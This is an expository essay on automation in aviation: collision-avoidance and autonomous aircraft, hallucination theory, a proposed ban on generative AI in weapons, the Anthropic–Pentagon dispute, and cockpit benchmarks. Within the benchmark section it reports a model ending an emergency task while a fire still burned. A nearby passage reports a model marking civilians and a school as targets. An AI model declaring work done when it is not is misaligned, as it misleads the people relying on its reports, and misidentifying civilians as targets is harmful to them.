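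Auto GCAS can't avoid a tower that is missing from its map, and it doesn't look for other aircraft. The Air Force accepted it under military procedures, so its record is little evidence of whether it would meet the civil limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. FAA-sponsored research has examined a version for small civil aircraft.

Airliners have for decades carried a computer called TCAS to help prevent collisions with other aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft by their radio replies and, if two are on course to come too close, advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. ACAS X, a family of systems meant to replace it, has separate versions for airliners, drones and helicopters. The airliner version has had an industry design standard since 2018.

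People sometimes describe ACAS X as AI, and its advice does come out of a computation instead of a list of handwritten rules. Its designers wrote a model of how aircraft move during an encounter and gave every outcome a cost: very high for a near-collision, much lower for an unnecessary alert or a change of advice. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the cheapest action in every situation:

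J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here s is the current situation (including the height difference, the climb rates and the time left), a is a possible piece of advice, C is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that the situation becomes s′ next. J is the lowest expected cost from that point on. A computer calculates these costs before the system flies and stores the results in a table, which the aircraft's equipment consults in flight. The designers used recordings of real air traffic to build the model, but the table contains no trained network. Researchers have trained neural networks to replace the large tables, but that work is separate and experimental.

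On an airliner, the pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, although some Airbus autopilots can follow the advice automatically. Pilots who fly it themselves aren't supposed to reconsider the advice. In July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The passenger jet's crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was advising them to climb. International procedures now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with the controller. For this one decision, in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision, pilots are expected to trust a narrow system over a person with general intelligence.

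### Passengers with no pilot aboard

The Chinese company EHang has gone furthest in removing the pilot. Its EH216-S is an electric aircraft with sixteen propellers and two seats, both for passengers. The Civil Aviation Administration of China certified the design in October 2023, under special conditions it wrote for the aircraft because the ordinary rules assume a pilot. In March 2025 the agency gave two companies the first certificates to operate the EH216-S commercially, starting with sightseeing flights.

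The aircraft flies a stored route between prepared landing sites, within a range of about 30 kilometres. People on the ground choose the route and decide whether the weather is good enough. They monitor each flight from a control centre and can order the aircraft to land. Following a stored route does not require machine learning. EHang reported tens of thousands of test flights before certification, but most were in similarly restricted conditions.

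This challenges the claim more directly than automatic landing does, because a national regulator has accepted a narrow system that carries members of the public from take-off to landing without a pilot aboard. But its range is short, and control-centre staff still do part of the captain's job. Chinese certification doesn't bind European or American regulators, who would have to judge the evidence themselves.

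### Three programmes that still need approval

Joby, Merlin and Reliable Robotics are trying to automate longer flights. All three test on the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that often carries cargo.

Joby Aviation's autonomous Caravan received the most publicity in 2026. The company's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) reports that the aircraft flew 3,199 miles from California to the North Carolina coast in September with no control inputs from the safety pilot, who was aboard and could have taken over. The aircraft taxied, took off, navigated and landed by itself, including at a busy airport in Phoenix. Case's *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight* explains that it made the journey in stages during a month-long tour, so the distance is the total of several flights.

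A pilot on the ground, at times 2,323 miles away, supervised the trip. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) calls the arrangement "supervised autonomy". The remote pilot is legally the pilot in command, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control. Joby credits the aircraft with rerouting around thunderstorms in real time, but because changing the flight plan is one of the remote pilot's tasks, it is unclear whether the software chose the detours, as a captain would, or only flew them, as an autopilot would.

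It is also unclear where Joby uses machine learning. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* describes the Caravan landing at unfamiliar airfields with the help of onboard sensors and external imagery. Case adds that Xwing, the company that first developed the system, worked on computer vision and on detecting other aircraft. Engineers often use trained networks for both tasks, but Joby doesn't say in its two announcements whether this aircraft relied on any. A learned component that only checks another system's output needs much less evidence for approval than one that guides the landing.

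Szondy (2026) reports in *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* that Joby flew under an experimental certificate. The company counts more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours, which is useful experience but very little compared with what is needed to demonstrate the failure rates that certification requires. Case notes that to fly cargo with an empty cockpit, Joby would have to show that remote supervision can cover the safety pilot's role.

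Merlin has been more open about where its learned component is. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system with two main parts. A flight-control computer directs the aircraft's path. A separate communication system interprets controllers' spoken instructions, composes replies and can turn a heading, altitude or speed into a command for the flight-control computer. The machine learning is in the communication system, where it handles natural language.

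Speech recognition is a reasonable use of machine learning because, although controllers use a restricted vocabulary, accents, noise and overlapping transmissions make it hard to write rules for recognising what they say. The flight-control computer can stay conventional and accept only a few kinds of command, but a recognition error can still produce a valid one. If the system transcribes "one one thousand" as "one zero thousand", the resulting command sends the aircraft to the wrong altitude. Radio procedure offers some protection, because pilots repeat instructions back and controllers listen for errors.

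In Merlin's tests, a person provides another check. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace* describes a Rhode Island flight in which the system listened to a mock controller and answered by radio. The aircraft started its turn after the test pilot said "Authorize". The system was therefore less autonomous in that exchange than it looked with the pilot's hands idle.

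By August 2026 New Zealand's aviation authority, working with the FAA, had completed a review of how Merlin tested and verified the software in both parts. Merlin says it has also agreed with the regulator on what evidence the machine learning will require. That doesn't mean Merlin has produced the evidence, and the system does not yet have final certification. But a regulator would be unlikely to agree on the evidence if it thought the job required general intelligence.

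In November 2023, Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, flew a Caravan from Hollister for about twelve minutes with nobody aboard, while a pilot supervised from a control centre some fifty miles away. The company has based its certification case on conventional software and navigation equipment. Earlier that year, the FAA accepted its plan for showing compliance, though this did not amount to approval of the aircraft. Reliable's choice means that a developer does not have to use machine learning to remove the pilot from the cockpit or automate a whole flight.

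### How much depends on the people behind them

A critic could object that these systems only look independent because people have arranged everything around them, since they act for a short time, in restricted conditions, or with someone ready to step in. The table compares them on those three points.

| System | What it does by itself | For how long | Who can step in | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
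| Fog landing with no decision height | Final descent and landing | About 8 to 24 seconds below the alert height | Pilots, with little or no outside view | Civil, routine use |
| Garmin Autoland | Chooses an airport, flies there and lands | About 20 minutes or more | Nobody, if the only pilot is unconscious | Civil, emergencies only |
| Auto GCAS | Rolls level and pulls up | A few seconds | The pilot, if conscious | Military |
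| ACAS X on an airliner | Chooses a climb or descent | Less than a minute | Pilots, who normally fly it | Civil design standard |
| EHang EH216-S | Flies a stored route | A whole short flight | Staff on the ground | Civil, in China |
| Joby's Caravan | Taxis, takes off, flies and lands | Whole flights | Safety pilot and remote pilot | Experimental |
| Merlin's system | Interprets instructions and flies | Most of a test flight | Test pilot | Experimental |
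| Reliable Robotics' Caravan | Taxis, takes off, flies and lands | A whole test flight | Remote pilot | Experimental |

Auto GCAS is a counterexample to the claim that AI needs general intelligence for every safety-critical role. Keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground is safety-critical even though it takes only seconds, and the system can do it while the pilot is unconscious. Objecting that Auto GCAS merely assists a pilot who does the real flying would narrow the claim to the pilot's role as a whole.

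Most of the table is weak evidence against the captain reading. A captain spends a flight deciding whether the plan still makes sense, and in nearly every case here a person still makes that decision. Pilots judge whether the fog, wind and equipment are within limits for an automatic landing. Ground staff decide whether an EH216-S should take off. In this sense the operation still relies on general intelligence, but people apply it before the flight or from a distance. Jason Ambrosi, president of the largest North American pilots' union, goes further, telling CNN that technology will never be a substitute for the pilots on an aircraft. His union has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford researcher who helped to develop ACAS X, has less of an interest in it, and he also says that the industry has "a long way to go" in hardening the newer AI-assisted systems.

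Garmin Autoland is the exception. If the only pilot of a small aircraft passes out, no one aboard can fly and no one on the ground can take the controls. Autoland then replaces the captain in exactly the sense that the captain reading describes, and the FAA has approved this narrow system for that situation. Anyone who still holds the captain reading has to limit it to routine flights, where the machine replaces a healthy pilot and compares much less favourably. Autoland has never yet had to replace an incapacitated pilot, since both pilots near Denver were awake.

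Remotely supervised aircraft must also act alone sometimes, because radio and satellite links can fail. If no pilot is aboard, the aircraft is then on its own until the link returns or it lands. Developers usually give it a fixed procedure, such as continuing on a route that controllers already know and landing at a chosen airport. A narrow system can follow this procedure. Whether the procedure is good enough depends on how often a lost link coincides with another problem, such as a storm over the chosen airport or a failing engine.

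## Hallucination as a reason not to deploy

Automatic landing, Garmin Autoland and the collision-avoidance systems all work without a language model. But people who object to AI in a cockpit are often thinking of language models, and one of their main reasons is hallucination, which is output that is false or unsupported but presented as if it were known. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it similarly, as a model confidently generating an untrue answer.

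People also use the word "hallucination" for errors that have other causes. The table shows how four faults could arise as an aircraft approaches a runway.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | A measuring device gives wrong data | Ice blocks a speed probe | Other speed probes |
| Perception error | The data are sound, but the software misinterprets them | A vision system takes a taxiway for the runway | A map or the radio beams |
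| Planning error | The software has the situation right but chooses a bad action | The planned descent is too steep for the aircraft to slow down | A check against the aircraft's limits |
| Hallucination | A model supplies information that has no basis | An assistant gives a landing speed that is not in the handbook | The handbook |

Different faults need different checks. A second speed probe can reveal that the first is blocked, but a second language model may repeat the first one's hallucination, because both may have learned the same false generalisation from similar text. The categories can overlap. A language model that describes a runway that isn't in a camera image has made a perception error and also hallucinated.

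### Why language models do it

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns in a vast collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to both stages.

Their account of pretraining compares generating a statement with judging one. A model that generates only valid statements must in effect have rejected all the invalid ones, so generating is at least as hard as judging. To measure how well a model judges, they use a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that:

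err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_judge is the share of the mixture that it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

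Suppose someone's birthday never appears in the training text, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the mixture. With one right date, 364 wrong ones and no miscalibration, the lower bound on the error rate is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

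Kalai and colleagues prove a related result for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Aircraft handbooks contain many such facts. A model cannot reliably work out one aircraft's emergency speeds or switch positions from those of other types, and text about an uncommon aircraft may mention them only once or twice. Greater intelligence would not help much, because there is no pattern to find. Better models do avoid other kinds of hallucination. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, counts them correctly.

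The bound applies to models straight after pretraining, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Post-training could move a language model in that direction, but they argue that the usual tests discourage developers from doing this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way.

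They propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a mistake is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering and should abstain.

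Safety-critical work would need a much higher confidence threshold. If the acceptable error rate were one in a million, the penalty for a mistake would be 999,999 points, and developers would need millions of test questions to check that the model's confidence was accurate at that level. Rabanser and colleagues found that on one of their two benchmarks, recent models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than earlier models' did.

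Abstaining also has a drawback in flight. If a crew asks an assistant for a speed and it answers "I don't know", they can look it up in the handbook. But an aircraft with no crew still has to do something, so abstaining helps only if another part of the system can take over.

### Cummings's argument for a ban

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and a former US Navy fighter pilot, wants governments to keep generative AI out of weapons. Generative AI means models that produce text, images or sound, including language models. The case appears in a 2025 position paper by Cummings, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, which extends it to every safety-critical system. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, adds more evidence from cars. The argument runs roughly as follows:

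1. Generative AI hallucinates often, and nobody can predict when.
2. Weapons and other safety-critical systems sometimes face great uncertainty, which calls for a kind of reasoning that generative AI lacks.
3. Neural networks in self-driving cars already perceive things that aren't there and cope badly with uncertainty, so generative AI in more complex systems will do the same.
4. People cannot supervise such a system closely enough to catch its errors in time.
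5. So nobody should let generative AI control a safety-critical system until developers can predict its hallucinations and test it in realistic conditions.

To support premise 1, Cummings cites hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing, 58% for ChatGPT 4 in legal analysis, and 33% to 79% for what were then OpenAI's latest models. These figures come from different tests, so they don't give a general rate, and the models are now old. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less.

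The unpredictability of hallucinations matters more than their exact rate, because engineers can work around a fault if they know when to expect it. Kalai and colleagues' theory helps a little, since it implies that hallucinations will be most common on rare facts without a pattern. But engineers can't use it to predict which answers will be wrong.

Cummings also describes neural networks as non-deterministic, meaning that the same input gives a different output each time. That is true of language models as people usually run them, because the software picks each word partly at random. But a frozen vision network normally gives the same output for the same image. Its errors can still be hard to foresee, since nobody can test it on every possible image.

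Premise 2 depends on dividing reasoning into four levels. The lowest is skill, such as keeping a drone balanced, and the next is following rules, such as staying inside an area. Cummings thinks conventional automation and ordinary machine learning already do both very reliably in drones. The third level, knowledge-based reasoning, begins where the stored rules no longer fit. In 2023, for example, the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone after a Russian jet dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, and time delays prevented its remote crew from stepping in. The highest level is expertise, such as American commanders needed during the 1991 Gulf War to judge whether a factory with a sign identifying it as a baby milk plant was really a weapons plant.

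This is another form of the argument from novelty, and it accepts narrow systems for the two lower levels. The evidence that generative AI fails at the higher levels is dated. Much of it comes from tests of GPT-4, which succeeded in about 12% of planning attempts and about 10% of route-finding attempts. The general claims that generative AI cannot reliably do mathematics or reason about space are also out of date. But GPT-6.2 Astra's results with the humanoid robot were perfect on some spatial tasks and poor on others, so reliability remains a problem despite better reasoning.

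### From language models to vehicle perception

Premise 3 is the most disputable step. Cummings acknowledges that self-driving cars do not use generative AI, "at least for now". But their neural networks sometimes detect obstacles that don't exist, and the car then brakes hard and may be hit from behind. Engineers call this phantom braking, while Cummings calls it hallucination. The later paper attributes half of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 to "possible" false detections.

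Language models and object detectors have more in common than the word "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues derive language models' errors from classification errors, and an object detector is a classifier. Both can fail on inputs unlike their training data. The second cause of hallucination, tests that reward guessing, does not apply so well to detectors because they aren't scored that way. A detector's makers also choose how readily it reports an obstacle. If they make it more sensitive, it will miss fewer pedestrians but the car will brake for more shadows. Some phantom braking may therefore result from caution, whereas an invented landing speed has no such benefit.

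If premise 3 justified a ban, the ban would have to cover every learned detector, including those in ordinary driver-assistance systems. Cummings doesn't go that far, and in 2026 recommended rigorous testing rather than an outright ban on AI in weapons. Household devices and the path planners of commercial aircraft use much the same AI, so a general ban would be impractical.

Premise 4 is stronger for weapons than for airliners. Cummings argues that operators who receive many false reports under time pressure become overloaded and may then follow the machine's recommendations without question (automation bias). A weapon can also act too fast for anyone to intervene. Airline pilots may have minutes to check a suggested diversion airport, but only seconds to check a command near the ground.

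Cummings also answers the objection that a ban would keep developers from discovering how their systems fail. She agrees that learned systems cannot mature in simulation alone, since companies found out how common phantom braking was only by putting cars on the road. Her solution, which does not require general intelligence, is a national research programme on predicting hallucinations, together with physical test ranges where developers can stage rare situations.

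### Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons

In 2026 an AI company used the reliability argument against its own product. The US Department of Defense had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It then reportedly asked the companies to allow "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Those purposes could include fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

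In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused the department's terms on 26 February and insisted on two exceptions. He excluded mass domestic surveillance to protect civil liberties, and fully autonomous weapons because, he wrote, today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough". He did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

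Amodei also wrote that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons could not exercise the critical judgment of trained troops. This is closer to the captain reading because it concerns judgment as well as error rates. But he proposes research on reliability, oversight and guardrails as remedies, not a more general AI.

The Pentagon's public reply was mostly about who should decide. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). The government later argued in court that Anthropic's restrictions could cause uncertainty about permitted uses and might disable military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal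 judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the refusal by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies that could expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts over separate designations. In August a federal judge in California blocked one as "illegal and baseless". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the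 government", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Constantin (2026) reported that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September (*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

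The litigation concerns the Secretary's powers, so it is unlikely to settle whether the models are reliable enough. The two sides may be closer on reliability than they appear from the lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. OpenAI, which still works with the Pentagon, says its contracts also rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

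Amodei's statement gives no error rates, but a test from November 2026 does. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes how the evaluation company Vals AI asked language models to mark military targets in images. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians. In satellite photographs of an Iranian town where a school stands beside a military compound, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never marked it.

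These are perception errors more than hallucinations, since the school was there. They support Amodei's judgment of Anthropic's own models, but the difference between the companies suggests that not every language model makes this mistake. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable". In October it had already barred customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control.

### A simulator study with 23 pilots

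The most direct evidence that a hallucination could bring down an aircraft comes from a flight simulator. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues gave each of 23 volunteer pilots one of two AI assistants and had them fly a simulated Beech G36, a small plane, from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. At its maximum weight and in very hot air, the plane could barely climb. The researchers modelled the study's two scenarios on real accidents.

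One assistant was a language model, Claude 3 Opus, which could search a database of aircraft manuals, airport information and instructional videos. It answered questions by voice or text but had no connection to the instruments. The other, LISA, was a narrower system that used rules and machine learning to compare the state of the flight with past accident reports. It read the instruments and gave short warnings without being asked.

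In the first scenario the engine was losing power, and the only clue was that it reached 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The right response was to abandon the take-off, which none of the pilots with the language model did, compared with 80% of those with LISA. In the second scenario the engine worked, but pilots needed to choose the safer runway, leave the flaps up and climb above the mountains without stalling. All of the LISA group succeeded, compared with 36% of the language-model group.

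Two pilots consulted the language model during the second scenario, and it gave them the wrong flap setting. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly down, but in those conditions the G36 needed them up. The answer confirmed what many pilots already assumed, and Arnold and colleagues report that it contributed to two crashes. The model made the error even though the aircraft's manual was in its database.

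However, the language model did not cause most of the failures. Nine of the eleven pilots who had it didn't use it in the second scenario, and seven of the eleven failed, so at least five failed without consulting it. The study also had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show whether having the language model made pilots worse on average.

The comparison also gave LISA an advantage, because it had access to the instruments and had been trained on accidents like the ones in the test. Claude 3 Opus was released in 2024, and a current model connected to the instruments might do much better. Even so, the narrower assistant was more successful, and it did not need general intelligence to warn pilots about a weak engine.

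### Language models operating the switches

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and let them act in a simulated cockpit. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, who works the switches and runs the emergency procedures while another pilot controls the flight path. It handles emergencies such as an engine fire or a failed alternator in one of two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S or a Piper PA-44. A simulated fire goes out only if the model takes the required steps. To succeed, the model must reach every goal in the aircraft's official procedure without breaking any safety rule.

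The researchers gave 12 models 73 tasks and ran each task three times. The table shows the three best models and the weakest.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks with all three attempts successful | Attempts with no safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

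GPT-5.6-sol succeeded three times running on 53.4% of tasks. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, that figure would have been about 38% (0.726³), so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It succeeded 97% of the time when an engine failed in flight in the Piper, but only 47% of the time when there was an electrical fire in the Cessna, a task at which nine of the other models never succeeded.

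The safety figure must be converted to a rate per flight hour before it can be compared with a certification limit. If an aircraft had an emergency of this kind once in 10,000 flight hours, for example, a model that breaks a safety rule in 2.7% of such emergencies would do so 2.7 times per million flight hours. That is 2,700 times the airliner limit for a catastrophic failure condition, but within the limit for a major one. Whether this rate is acceptable therefore depends on the consequences of breaking the rule and whether the other pilot can correct the error.

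Most of the failures were not hallucinations. In two-thirds of the failed attempts, the model achieved the critical goals but left other parts of the procedure undone. Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failures by four of the models in detail and found that in 54% of them, the model skipped a required step or reversed a correct setting for no visible reason, although it had handled the same step properly in another run. A pilot who forgot different items each time would also be hard to trust, but checklists are the usual remedy for forgetting.

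In 39% of the failures, the model gave a reason that conflicted with the handbook. In one of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery on during an electrical fire because that seemed normal. The fire kept burning, and the warning was still on each time the model checked. The model opened the cabin vents, restored the power and ended the task anyway.

Some of these mistaken reasons recurred in at least three of the four models, and they sounded sensible as general aviation knowledge. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of attempts on the groups of tasks where these reasons were common, compared with 80% on a control set that weak models had found about equally hard. Across all 12 models, a model that scored ten points higher overall scored only about four points higher on those tasks, but about twelve points higher on the rest. Greater general ability therefore helped least where a particular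 aircraft differed from the usual pattern, which is where Kalai and colleagues' theory suggests models would have trouble.

The models had to work from memory, without the handbook's emergency procedures or a checklist. Real crews have both, so a model given them might do considerably better. The test also has no scores from human pilots and does not cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Two other benchmarks test parts of the job without a working cockpit. PilotBench uses real flight data to test whether a language model can predict an aircraft's path and attitude. Yuan and colleagues report that the models did worse in phases of flight where conditions change quickly, which is one reason they left flight control to the other pilot. Pre-Flight has 300 multiple-choice questions, mainly about regulations and airport operations. The best model's score rose from about 75% in early 2025 to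 82.7% in 2026. Aviation professionals scored about 95% in a small informal quiz. The score counts only correct answers, so it doesn't measure whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

### Which systems the argument reaches

These results are good evidence against giving today's language models sole authority over an aircraft. GPT-5.6-sol failed more than a quarter of the time even though someone else was flying. But the results are not evidence against a system that contains no language model.

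Auto GCAS, for example, can miss a tower that is not on its map, but it cannot invent a mountain from patterns in training text. Autoland's false announcement near Denver could loosely be called a hallucination because it sounded certain. But it came from a fixed script, so engineers can find the line, see when it will play and change it. They cannot do the same for a wrong flap setting that comes from a model's billions of numerical weights.

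The runway finder that Valentin and colleagues trained can misplace a runway corner without indicating any uncertainty, so Cummings's concern about perception applies to it. But its output is always a set of positions in an image, and another instrument can check those positions. A language model's answer could be about anything, and checking it may require as much knowledge as producing it.

Merlin's communication system is the hardest case because it uses machine learning to handle language, and Cummings notes that speech-transcription models also hallucinate. An invented altitude could reach the flight-control computer just as a misheard one could, so the argument from hallucination applies to this component and the commands it can send.

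## Do unforeseen emergencies call for general reasoning?

A system without a language model cannot hallucinate a flap setting, but the argument from novelty still applies to it. Premise 2 of that argument is that only general reasoning can handle situations no designer foresaw. People who defend this premise for aviation usually cite three emergencies in which the crew did something that was not on any checklist.

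### Three crews beyond their checklists

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232, a three-engined DC-10 with 296 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet when a disc in its tail engine broke apart. The failure disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces on the wings and tail, so the pilots' flight controls stopped working. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reported in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) that the manufacturer, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had all considered the loss of all three systems too unlikely to need a procedure.

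The aircraft started to turn and descend to the right. The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings came level. The crew then steered with the two remaining engines. Extra thrust on one side swings the nose towards the other, the swept wings turn that swing into a bank, and the bank turns the aircraft. Controlling height was harder. An aircraft whose tail surfaces are stuck keeps returning to one speed. If it slows down, it sinks, gains too much speed and climbs again, in a cycle that takes about a minute. The crew could damp the cycle only with small, well-timed changes of thrust, and a manoeuvre made this way could take 20 to 40 seconds to take effect.

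An off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came forward and worked the two throttles. The aircraft reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure, but its right wing dropped just before touchdown and it broke up. The crash killed 112 people, including one who died a month later, and 184 survived. The NTSB had other DC-10 pilots fly the same failure in a simulator. They could control speed, direction or touchdown point separately but hardly ever together. The agency concluded that training would not have helped and that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

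The emergency was slightly less novel than it sounds. According to notes for the podcast Ready for Takeoff, the instructor had heard about an earlier Japan Airlines crash in which the crew lost all hydraulic control, wondered whether a pilot could control an aircraft with throttles alone, and practised doing so in a simulator.

The crew of US Airways Flight 1549 had much less time. On 15 January 2009, their Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese at about 3,000 feet, just after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Three and a half minutes later it was in the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. According to the NTSB's 2010 report, Airbus had written its checklist for double engine failures above 20,000 feet, because aircraft spend most of their time that high. The crew got through about a third of the three-page checklist and never reached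 the part about landing on water.

About ten seconds after the birds hit, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity, well before its turn in the checklist. That kept the flight computer's stall protection available. Within about a minute he had judged that he probably could not reach LaGuardia, and he soon ruled out Teterboro airport in New Jersey and chose the river. But under the workload he flew more slowly than he meant to, which contributed to a hard touchdown, and during the last 150 feet of the descent the computer limited how far he could raise the nose.

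In November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one of the four engines of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, shortly after it left Singapore. Fragments damaged about 650 wires, and the monitoring computer displayed one fault after another, each with a procedure. The crew had plenty of time but too many instructions, and needed about 50 minutes to work through them, according to *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), a report by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB. The ATSB found that the damage went beyond what the regulators' guidance on such failures had predicted.

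The crew did not do everything on the list. They decided against moving any more fuel between tanks because they did not know which parts of the fuel system were intact. One of them went into the cabin to look at the wing and saw fuel leaking from it. They tested how the aircraft handled before leaving the holding area, and again whenever they changed its configuration for landing.

The crew's calculation of the landing distance is a weaker example of improvisation, though people sometimes cite it as another feat. The crew entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight, and the software gave "no result" because at that weight it added a safety margin for every failure. When they entered the real weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, it added the margin only once and calculated that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare. The software was badly designed, since it could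 require a longer runway for a lighter aircraft, but the crew solved the problem by entering the correct weight. The aircraft landed with all 469 people unhurt. The autopilot had stayed usable for most of the flight, and later simulator tests showed that the damaged aircraft was still quite controllable.

Cummings's scale rises from skill through rules and knowledge to expertise, and these crews' tasks fall at different levels. Holding a glide speed is a skill, and following a checklist is rule-based. Recognising that a fuel procedure assumes pipes that may no longer exist takes knowledge. Choosing the river within a minute or so, with no chance to change the decision, comes close to expertise. If narrow systems can manage only the lower levels, these flights support premise 2. However, the scale ranks a task by how a person does it, and a computer may be able to do the same task by a simpler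 method.

### The rescues that nobody records

Pilots' unions say that famous emergencies are only a small part of what crews contribute. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by a NASA team in the magazine of ALPA, the largest North American pilots' union, argues that pilots spend most of their working time creating safe outcomes and preventing unsafe ones. BALPA, the British pilots' union, has joined a campaign called Safety Starts with 2 and is asking members for accounts of how they worked together to deal with technical faults, bad weather and other problems. Because BALPA is asking for success stories, the accounts will include few failures.

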